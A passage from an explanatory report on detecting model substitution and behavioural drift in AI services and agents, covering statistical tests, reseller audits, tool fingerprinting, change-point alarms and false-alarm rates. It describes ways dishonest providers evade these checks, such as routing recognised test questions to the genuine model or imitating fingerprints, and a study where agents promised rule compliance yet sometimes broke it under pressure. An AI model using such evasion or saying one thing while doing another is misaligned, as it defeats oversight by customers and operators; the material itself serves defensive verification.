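5. It checks whether the 100 values of $r_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

$U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's answer scores higher than 83 of the copy's answers and ties with two, $r_i$ falls between 0.83 and 0.85.

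If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution as the copy's 100 answers, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. A different model tends to use tokens to which the copy assigns lower probability, which raises its scores and pushes $r_i$ towards 1.

The fifth step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the $n$ values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

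$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(r_{(k)} - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For evenly spread values, this statistic averages about 0.17 and exceeds 0.46 only 5% of the time. If all 100 values were spread evenly over the upper half of the range, it would be about 8.3. The verifier rejects the claim if the statistic exceeds 0.46, so an honest service should fail about one test in twenty.

The other kind of error is to miss a substitute. A test's *power* is the chance that it catches one. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from the substitute between 0 and 100%, and averaged the power over that range:

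| What the service secretly did | Average power |
|---|---|
| Added a prompt that switches off safety rules | 0.86–0.90 |
| Rounded the weights to 4 bits | 0.39–0.64 |
| Rounded the weights to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 |

For two of the three models, this test detected 8-bit rounding no better than flagging services at random 5% of the time, which would score 0.05. It was very good at detecting hidden prompts, even though they do not change the weights.

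### Honest differences that look like a swap

A test that reacts to a dangerous hidden prompt may also react to a harmless one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues changed only the system message of five small open models, using a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, so every rejection was a false alarm about the model. Model Equality Testing gave 10 false alarms in 15 trials and the rank-based test gave 8. With a single space as the system message, Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models.

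Wang, Zhao and colleagues used the token counts that 75 services on OpenRouter reported for a known message to check whether the services followed the model's official format. They found that 44% did not, and that some had added hidden system prompts.

Temperature has a similar effect. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them, which gives 94% and 6%. A verifier whose own copy ran at temperature 1 would find the second word much rarer than expected, even though the model was the right one.

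Hardware and formatting can also affect test results. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama model on a different type of graphics processor, the rank-based test rejected it in 9.4% of trials instead of the intended 5%. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model. Model Equality Testing rejected the service in every trial, but in only about a fifth of trials after Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

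*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) handles these differences by changing the null hypothesis. It counts a service as honest if any of 16 to 19 listed configurations could have produced its answers. The list includes several temperatures, a default system prompt, lower precision and *penalties*, which make a model less likely to repeat words.

For each answer, they measure how surprising its tokens are to the verifier's copy of the model, compared with what the copy would expect of its own writing:

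$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

The surprise $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to token $t$ at temperature $T$. The expected value of the surprise is $H_t$ and its variance is $\sigma_t^2$. The verifier chooses the single temperature that brings the sum of the $z$ scores closest to zero, because a legitimate change of settings usually shifts the whole batch together. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

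The verifier sets the threshold by simulating many honest audits under each configuration on the list. For each configuration, it finds the number of unusual answers that 95% of the audits stay within, and it uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold. In audits of 200 answers, the threshold was 5 to 8, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that appeared to run the right model without unusual settings, and none failed more than 6.9% of audits. But when they removed the penalties from the list of configurations, the model developer's own service failed 26.9% of audits with short answers. Even with the full list, a service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

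Researchers also disagree about which changes to a model count as honest. Mei and colleagues accept weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, while Zhu and colleagues treat the same rounding as a substitution to catch. The right choice depends on what the provider promised. A customer who pays for full precision would want the rounding detected, so the verifier has to decide which changes matter before it sets the threshold.

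### When only some answers come from a substitute

A provider can save money and attract less attention by replacing only some of the answers. Suppose 10% come from a substitute, chosen at random, and the verifier has a perfect test for single answers. The chance that $n$ checks include at least one substitute answer is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

This first reaches 95% at $n = 29$. The verifier needs 59 checks if the substitute writes 5% of the answers, and 299 if it writes 1%.

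Real tests need more checks because they sometimes misjudge single answers. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of genuine answers, an honest service would have a 25% chance of at least one flag in 29 checks. The verifier therefore has to compare the number of flags with the number that honest services produce, as Mei and colleagues do.

With 200 requests and 10% substitution, their test had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. It easily detected models from other families. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. When one provider served the older model, the test detected it 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with longer ones. When the developer's own platform served it, the test never detected it with longer answers. After Mei and colleagues recalibrated the rank-based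 test and Model Equality Testing to allow for the same honest configurations, neither could detect 10% substitution by the main substitutes in the short-answer trials.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use multiple-choice questions, such as picking a letter, number or colour, and also estimate how many answers a substitute wrote. If a fraction $\pi$ of answers come from the substitute, the observed shares are a mixture:

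$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{claimed}} + \pi\,P_{\text{substitute}}$$

If the claimed model picks 7 in 60% of cases, the substitute in 30% and the service in 54%, then $\pi$, the share of requests the substitute answers, is 20%. Miao and colleagues tested this estimate only in simulations built from recorded answers. Their test for complete replacement has stronger support, as it detected most substitutes across 240 pairings of 16 models. It used five questions and 250 requests, and cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced.

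The mixture formula assumes that the provider chooses which answers to replace without regard to the question. A dishonest reseller could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of the test questions from four common types and mistook 1% of real users' requests for tests. Test questions that resemble ordinary requests, like those in the rank-based test, are harder to single out. For the pump order, the most useful test questions would look like purchasing messages.

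### An audit of unofficial resellers

The largest cause for concern so far is *shadow APIs*, unofficial resellers that offer well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for these services in the code behind papers from two research conferences, then searched for other projects that used the same web addresses. They found 17 services, used in 187 papers.

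Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17, between September and December 2025. They chose these three because they were popular, publicly accessible and offered the models of interest. They tested eight models from each, making 24 combinations. LLMmap matched 11 of these (45.83%) to a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones. Results from three popular services can't be read as a rate for the whole market.

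To measure how often the tests themselves fail, Zhang and colleagues built six services of their own, three honest and three with a known substitute:

| Test | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

At a 3% error rate, 24 combinations serving the advertised models would produce about one failure, so chance is unlikely to explain 11. It is less clear whether LLMmap identified the substitutes correctly. In four of the 11 failures, it named a larger or newer model than the one advertised. For example, it identified one service's GPT-5-mini as GPT-5, a substitution that would be unlikely to save the service money.

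LLMmap matched two services that sold GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. GLM-4-9B may only have been the nearest model on LLMmap's list, because the match was loose, at a distance of 21 to 24 on LLMmap's scale compared with 13 for the official service. The two services also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test on which another small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3.33%. Something was probably different about the services, though, because their answers also differed from the official ones under Model Equality Testing.

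LLMmap matched all three resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the advertised model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with little or no time to reason. If so, LLMmap's match was correct, but a customer who relied on it would still have received much worse answers.

### Fingerprints in an agent's actions

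An agent's choice of tools also reveals something about its model. AgentProv, a test by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. The test presents the tools in random order, with descriptions of similar length, so that neither order nor length decides the choice.

A full test uses 20 such situations, 50 times each. AgentProv represents the choices as a list of frequencies, $\varphi$, and measures the squared distance between the trusted copy and the service:

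$$T = \lVert \varphi_{\text{ref}} - \varphi_{\text{service}} \rVert^2$$

To find out how large $T$ can be by chance, the verifier pools the two sets of choices within each situation, splits them at random and recomputes $T$. It repeats this 1,000 times and rejects the service if the real $T$ is larger than 95% of the recomputed values.

AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and never rejected a model compared with itself. In 15 trials with altered system messages, it raised one false alarm, compared with 10 for Model Equality Testing. It is weaker at detecting partial substitution. In tests with two pairs of OpenAI models, it accepted a service that used the genuine model for half of its answers, and for one pair it accepted a service that used the genuine model for only 40%. A provider that replaces half of its answers undetected can still save a lot of money, although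 Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the test limits what a dishonest provider can gain.

AgentProv's tolerance of prompt changes suits a customer who only wants to know which model a provider runs, and who would consider an alarm about the prompt false. It suits the pump supplier less well, because the supplier also needs to know when the prompt changes. If someone removed the $20,000 cap from the purchasing agent's prompt at turn 7, the agent might go on choosing the same tools, and AgentProv would accept it.

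Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, tried to identify the models behind coding agents. They gave each agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- The agent fixes a bug, with or without an instruction to test the result.
- The agent runs some tests, which either work normally or fail once with a temporary error.
- The agent follows a specification, which either agrees or conflicts with an old test.

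Wang, Xie and colleagues turned each set of six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit and whether it investigated an error before trying again. They compared the results with those from earlier runs of 24 known models.

| Program that ran the agent | Right model named, out of 24 | Best earlier method | Unlisted models wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
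| OpenCode | 91.4% | 77.1% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 81.3% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 66.7% | 12.3% |

For the last column, Wang, Xie and colleagues removed some models from the list and allowed the method to answer "unknown". It still gave a listed name to 12 to 15% of the runs from unlisted models. Allowing "unknown" also reduced its success on listed models, where it correctly named and accepted only 71 to 76% of the runs.

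The verifier needs a separate set of reference runs for each program, because the program affects how the agent works. It must also know which program the agent uses, and the pump supplier doesn't know this. Every test run used a single model throughout, so nobody yet knows how the method would perform if the model changed partway through a run.

Wang, Xie and colleagues also cite research showing that a provider can make a weaker model imitate another model's fingerprint. They did not test their own method against such imitation.

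### A swap partway through a conversation

Most of these tests collect their reference answers in new conversations. Tian studied the harder case, in which a reseller uses the genuine model for the first few turns and then switches to a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because a customer's software resends the whole conversation with every request, so the reseller can wait to switch and still save much of the bill. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after turn 4 saved 52 to 61% of the bill.

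When a new model takes over a conversation, it reads the earlier turns and begins to write like the model that wrote them. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their style and set it to flag about 5% of genuine answers by mistake. When Claude Haiku 5.5 had written the whole conversation, the classifier flagged 87% of its answers as not Claude Sonnet 5.5's. When Haiku took over from Sonnet after turn 4, it flagged only 54%. When the original model was a DeepSeek model instead of Sonnet, detection fell from 97% to 72%. The effect was much smaller when the original model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

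To find out why, Tian rewrote the earlier turns in a third model's style without changing their content. The new model's answers became more like the third model's, so the imitation came largely from the style of the conversation. It was still present six turns after the switch. Training the classifier on conversations with a switch helped with substitute models that were in the training data, but made no difference for one that wasn't.

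Short questions such as "flip a coin" avoid this problem, but a long conversation also changes the genuine model's answers to them. The Gemma model picked 3 in 94% of new conversations, but picked 7 in 77% of cases when the question came late in a long one. A verifier using reference answers from new conversations would have wrongly flagged Gemma in every long session and Sonnet in 28% of them.

Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the reference model the same history. At each turn under test, the verifier sends the conversation so far to the official service several times and ranks the suspect answer among the replies, much as in the rank-based test. The verifier doesn't need the model's weights. If the reseller is honest, the suspect answer is equally likely to have any rank. LINEUP combines the ranks from several turns into one result.

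LINEUP caught 81% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions when using four official replies at each of four turns. The 16 extra requests cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The verifier must use the same settings as the suspect service, including how much reasoning the model does.

LINEUP needs more than one swapped turn to work well. With $m$ official replies, the chance of catching a swap in a single turn, at a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, is at most

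$$(m+1)\,\alpha$$

With four official replies and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the verifier has at most a 25% chance of detecting a different model. A genuine answer will come last out of five one time in five, so the verifier can flag only a quarter of last-place answers without exceeding that rate. If a different model wrote only the purchasing agent's turn 7, the verifier would need at least 19 official replies for certain detection to be possible.

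The manufacturer could use LINEUP to check a reseller, since it has the full conversation and could buy access to the official model. The supplier couldn't, because it doesn't have the system prompt, which is part of the conversation history.

### What a match and a mismatch support

A match supports the claim that the service behaved like the reference on the verifier's questions during the test, and a mismatch supports the claim that something differed. Miao and colleagues point out that a test like theirs can't show whether the cause was another model, a hidden prompt, an added tool or some other change. Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch evidence of substitution only when the answers also match a specific other model, and they don't consider even that proof.

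The error rates from Zhang and colleagues' six services give some idea of how strong each result is:

| Result | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 32 times as likely from a substituting service as from an honest one | 17 times |
| Match | 19 times as likely from an honest service as from a substituting one | 5 times |

These ratios apply only to substitutes like the three in that experiment. When some models are rounded to 8 bits, the rank-based test accepts the rounded version about as often as the original, so a match is almost no evidence that the model hasn't been rounded. The probability that a flagged service has changed its model also depends on how common such changes are.

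If the manufacturer found a mismatch, it would have good reason to repeat the test with the settings and conversation history held fixed and to ask its provider for an explanation, but not yet to accuse the provider of fraud. If the supplier learned of a mismatch before it shipped the order, it could run the credit check it had skipped, which would cost little even if the alarm were false.

A match also does not show who is running the model. Thousands of operators may use the same model, and a thief's agent could match the manufacturer's perfectly.

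## Behavioural drift, session anomalies and false alarms

A fingerprint compares an agent's answers with those of a known model. The supplier has no such model, but it can compare the purchasing agent's behaviour with how it behaved before, and a sudden change might reveal a swap at turn 7. However, agents vary from run to run even when nobody has changed them.

### How much an unchanged agent varies

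Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models.

The agents usually called the same tools in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequences from two runs had an average similarity of 0.87, about what two eight-step runs would score if they differed in one step. The details they passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, scored only 0.69. The final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. A verifier should therefore give more weight to an agent's tool calls than to the wording of its messages.

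Normal variation also depends on the model and the task. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71 for its sequences and GPT-4.1-mini 0.92. Vague requests lowered agreement on details from 0.72 to 0.52. Newer agents vary too. When *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on the same tasks, the pass rate on easy tasks had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

*Drift* is a change larger than this ordinary variation. To measure it, a verifier runs the old agent twice and the new one once, and counts how often each shows some behaviour. If the rates are $r_{\text{old}}$, $r_{\text{repeat}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$, the agent has drifted when

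$$|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}| > |r_{\text{repeat}} - r_{\text{old}}|$$

and the 95% confidence interval for the difference on the left excludes zero.

### What agents promise and what they do

This definition comes from *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026), which studies what happens when an operator moves an agent to a new model. The researchers gave three open models the same persona, which described rules as non-negotiable, and the same invented memories of resisting pressure. On each of 96 test items from 12 regulated fields, each agent had to choose between options, only some of which complied with the rules, and then answer someone who pushed back.

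Before each test, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Another model rated the strength of this promise from 1 to 5 and judged whether the agent's final choice complied. With five runs per item and four versions of each agent, the study had 5,760 runs.

| Model | Promise rated 4 or 5 | Complied under pressure | Change when the same agent ran again |
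|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 100% | 97.1% | 0.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94.5% | 0.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% | 0.5 points |

Switching between Gemma and GLM changed compliance by 3.3 points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. Kang and colleagues count both changes as drift, but the evidence for the second is weak because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 points and they did not correct for testing several pairs. The 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek could easily be chance.

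The promises did not help tell the models apart, because every model made a strong promise in every run, including the runs that ended in a violation. If the supplier asks the purchasing agent at turn 8 whether it still respects the $20,000 cap, the agent will probably say yes whichever model is answering, so the answer is almost no evidence of which model it is. A more specific question might work better, but Kang and colleagues did not try one.

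Observing the agent's behaviour is more informative but slow. By a standard calculation, a verifier would need to test each agent about 620 times to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 97.1% compliance rate from a 93.8% rate.

Removing the persona and the memories lowered Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points, more than any change of model had, but barely affected the other two models' compliance. An operator can therefore change an agent more by rewriting its instructions than by replacing its model, but how much more depends on the model.

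### A new model with old habits

Kang and colleagues started every test in a new conversation, but a model that takes over at turn 7 has six turns written by the previous model in its context. Choi, Hwang and colleagues studied this situation in *New Model, Old Habits* (October 2026), using long series of shopping, travel and search tasks. They changed the model between tasks, not during one, but left the earlier tasks in the context, so the new model was in much the same position as a replacement at turn 7.

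For habits such as the length of a search query or how often the model mentions the budget, they computed

$$\pi = \frac{v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{new}}}{v_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{new}}}$$

$v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ are the averages for each model working alone, and $v_{\text{after}}$ is the new model's average after it inherits the old model's history. $\pi$ is 0 if the new model's average stays the same and 1 if it matches the old model's. For example, if the old model averages 12 words per query and the new one averages 4 alone and 10 after the change, $\pi$ is 0.75.

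In shopping and travel planning, the new model moved towards the old one's habits, whether it was the larger or the smaller of the two. When the larger Qwen3.5-27B took over from the smaller Qwen3.5-4B in the shopping tasks, it mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The smaller model searched in more detail when it took over from the larger one.

This supports Tian's finding that a replacement imitates the style of the conversation it joins, and extends it to reasoning and tool use. A cheap substitute can therefore also seem more capable than it is. The small Qwen model completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks on average with the larger model's full history, compared with 14.7% with only a summary.

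Summarising the history reduced the imitation in all three kinds of task, and removing only the old model's reasoning also reduced it. A swap should therefore be easier to detect after the operator's software has compacted the conversation, or when a provider withholds one model's reasoning from another. But the verifier would need a baseline from other compacted sessions, because losing part of the history may change the original model's behaviour too.

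Swapping models can have little effect on results or even improve them. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write a conversation and another write only the last turn. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. The switch had a statistically significant effect for 16 pairs on one benchmark and 18 on the other, when chance alone would produce about four. On the benchmark with the larger effects, changes in success rate ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 13. An alarm that responds only to worse answers would miss the gains, and most pairs showed no clear effect even over 200 conversations. Khraishi and colleagues recommend that operators record which model wrote each turn, which is much simpler than inferring it afterwards.

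### Testing for a change of prompt

A verifier can also test whether a particular system prompt is still in use, a problem sometimes called *prompt membership inference*. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, developed for companies that suspect a competitor of copying their prompt. The test uses an *encoder*, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

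1. The owner puts 25 fixed questions to its own agent, three times each, and averages the lists for each question $k$. Call the average $\mu_k$.
2. It repeats this with an unrelated prompt from the same field, which gives $\mu_k^{u}$. This shows how similar two answers are merely because they answer the same question.
3. It puts the questions to the suspect agent, which gives $\mu_k^{*}$.
4. For each question, it computes

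$$\delta_k = \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{*}) - \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{u})$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If $\delta_k$ is positive for more than half of the questions, the test classifies the suspect as using the same prompt.

When the suspect ran a reworded copy, 78.6% of the questions gave a positive result. If the questions were independent, a majority of 25 would be positive more than 99.9% of the time. That figure covers only the copies the test should recognise. Chen and colleagues assume that an unrelated prompt gives a $\delta_k$ near zero on average, so a cut-off of exactly zero could wrongly pass many of them. A careful verifier would set a higher cut-off based on its own trials.

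A change of model weakens the test. It ranked a copied prompt above an unrelated one in 87.6% of comparisons when both agents ran on the same model, and in 72.5% when they ran on different models. On a task with very short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced the same-model figure from 97.8% to 54.7%, which is close to chance.

The test is also not sensitive enough for the pump order. Copies stayed recognisable after a complete rewrite because the test measures a prompt's general effect on the agent's behaviour. If someone deleted only the $20,000 cap, the answers to 25 ordinary questions would probably look the same. The verifier should include questions that the agent would answer differently under the two prompts. Given what Kang and colleagues found about promises, the supplier would learn more by offering the agent a $21,000 order than by asking whether it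 has a limit.

An operator that only wants to know whether something has changed can use cheaper questions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses *border inputs*, questions for which two first words are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change can make one of the words disappear from the answers. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that need the same access, but it requires control of the temperature, which some newer models no longer allow.

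Such sensitive tests also react to changes that nobody would consider a swap. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors services by sending 800 short requests every few hours. In trials with hourly checks, the system detected a new model, a new version, lower precision and different server software at the next check. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In real use, it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware supplier.

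### Looking for a change within 12 turns

These tests compare hundreds of answers, but the supplier has only 12 messages. *Change-point detection* is the branch of statistics for detecting a change soon after it happens without too many false alarms. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should use it to monitor deployed models. The best-known method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change.

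Suppose the original purchasing agent repeats the part number in 20% of its messages and its replacement does so in 60%. For each message $i$, the supplier computes

$$Z_i = \log\frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{new agent})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{old agent})}, \qquad S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + Z_i)$$

A message with the part number adds $\ln(0.6/0.2)$, about 1.10, to the total $S_i$. A message without it subtracts about 0.69, but the total never falls below zero. The supplier raises an alarm when $S_i$ reaches a threshold $h$. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves that an unchanged agent will then take, on average, at least $e^h$ turns to produce a false alarm.

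If the supplier wants at least 1,000 turns between false alarms, it can set $h$ to 6.9. But if the total is zero when the swap happens, it reaches only 6.6 even when all six remaining messages repeat the part number, so the session ends before the alarm can go off. With $h$ at 3.0, the alarm would catch about 60% of swaps by turn 12, but it would also go off in about 9% of honest sessions.

A cleverer formula than CUSUM would not help much. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes known lower limits on the detection delay for a given rate of false alarms, and CUSUM comes close to those limits when false alarms are rare. The supplier can do better only with more messages or with a behaviour that differs more between the two agents.

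Detection is harder in practice than in this example, because the supplier doesn't know the replacement's habits in advance. The subject also changes at turn 7, from prices to quantities and delivery, and even an unchanged agent would write differently about a new subject. Xie recommends modelling each response given what came before it, which here would mean comparing turn 7 with the agent's messages about delivery in past orders.

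If the manufacturer runs hundreds of sessions a day, it can combine evidence from all of them and may detect a lasting swap within hours.

### Session anomalies and their innocent causes

Some signs of a swap don't require statistics, because a recorded value simply changes. Each of them also has ordinary explanations.

| What changes | Possible innocent cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Model name in the provider's response | A safety fallback, or the retirement of the old model | The provider's record of attempts and its notices |
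| Backend identifier, a code that some providers return for their server setup | New software or hardware | The same test questions as before |
| List of tools | The operator added a tool, or a maintainer renamed one | The operator's record of approved changes |
| Number of turns | A dropped connection, a restored backup or compaction | Both companies' copies of the session |
| Response time | Busy servers, a longer conversation or more reasoning | Other sessions at the same hour |
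| Results from a tool | New data, or an update to software the tool depends on | Recorded test inputs |

The supplier can see missing turns and slow replies for itself. It learns about the rest only if the manufacturer tells it.

The hardest of these cases to notice is a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sends a tool up to 512 test inputs when an operator approves it, and stores the answers. Before later use, the software sends a random selection of the same inputs and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much from the stored ones.

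They tested the check with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools with versions that had the same descriptions but gave wrong results. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The check never rejected a genuine tool. Two altered tools always passed because none of the test inputs used the part that had changed. One of them calculated with a stored table of numbers, but the test inputs named tables that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The benchmark rated every task a success with or without the wrong values, so an operator that watched only for failed tasks would have missed them.

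They also monitored 59 real tools for 11 weeks, and 7 of them changed their answers while their version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools, whose answers changed with the weather. A tool that recommends Amazon documentation gradually changed all of its answers, probably because of the online service behind it. The other three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation, which had apparently brought in a different version of a supporting library. None of the seven showed evidence of malice.

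### Why most alarms are false

Innocent changes matter so much because swaps are probably rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a swap, and the supplier's alarm catches 95% of swaps and goes off in 1% of honest sessions. In 100,000 sessions, the alarm would catch 95 of the 100 swaps and go off in 999 of the 99,900 honest sessions. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, would come from swaps.

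The 12-turn alarm with the low threshold would do far worse, catching 60 swaps but raising about 9,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

These figures depend heavily on how common swaps are, which nobody knows. If one session in 100 contained a swap, 49% of the first alarm's warnings would be real. An operator that buys from an unofficial reseller may have good reason to assume a higher rate.

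A second alarm of a different kind helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Each alarm is 95 times as likely to go off in a swapped session as in an honest one, so two that agree multiply the odds by 95 twice:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 95 \times 95 \approx 9$$

At odds of 9 to 1, 90% of double alarms are real. But both alarms go off in only about 90% of swapped sessions, compared with 95% for a single alarm.

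The assumption that alarms are independent is doubtful, because one innocent event can easily set off two of them. When Parasail moved to new hardware, its response times may well have changed along with its answers. An approved edit to a prompt changes both the prompt's hash and the agent's behaviour. A supplier that asks two language models whether a message looks odd has the same problem, because language models' errors are correlated, according to evidence cited in *Many Steps into One* (2026).

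The next table shows how quickly the benefit disappears as the second alarm repeats more of the first one's false alarms. The share of swaps that set off both alarms is fixed at 90%.

| Chance that the second alarm repeats a false alarm | Double alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 23% |

Misses can also be correlated, since a replacement that imitates the old model's style may get past every alarm based on style. Before relying on two alarms, an operator should count how often both go off in the same session, using sessions it knows to be genuine.

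### Graded responses

If nine alarms in ten are false, the supplier can't cancel an order every time one goes off. It can start with cheap responses and move to more disruptive ones as the evidence or the stakes increase:

1. *Log the anomaly.* This costs almost nothing and lets the supplier compare sessions later.
2. *Re-authenticate.* The supplier asks the agent to sign a new nonce. This can expose an impostor without the key, but a swapped agent will pass.
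3. *Probe.* The supplier asks a test question, such as whether the agent will accept an order above its cap. One answer is weak evidence, so it should compare several with earlier ones.
4. *Pause.* The supplier holds the shipment and calls the manufacturer on the number in the contract.
5. *End the session.* The supplier refuses the order and keeps the signed records.

Xie lists similar options for operators, including a human review, a switch to a fallback system and the suspension of a single feature.

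A rough calculation can help choose between them. Most swaps are not attacks, so suppose one in ten is part of a fraud that would cost the supplier $20,000. After a single alarm, the chance of a swap is about 9% and the expected loss is about $170. A $20 phone call that would expose the fraud is worthwhile, but a delay that costs $200 is not. After two alarms that share some of their false positives, the chance of a swap might be 23% and the expected loss about $460, which would justify the delay.

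A change of delivery address at turn 7 increases the risk by itself, so the supplier could reasonably call the manufacturer about it even without an alarm. The manufacturer can confirm the address whichever model wrote the message.

Automatic pauses also let outsiders disrupt a session. If the supplier stopped at every change of model, a competitor could block the order by triggering a safety fallback. The supplier should therefore end a session only for stronger reasons, such as a key mismatch that the manufacturer can't explain, a broken hash chain, or a statement from the manufacturer that it did not approve the change.
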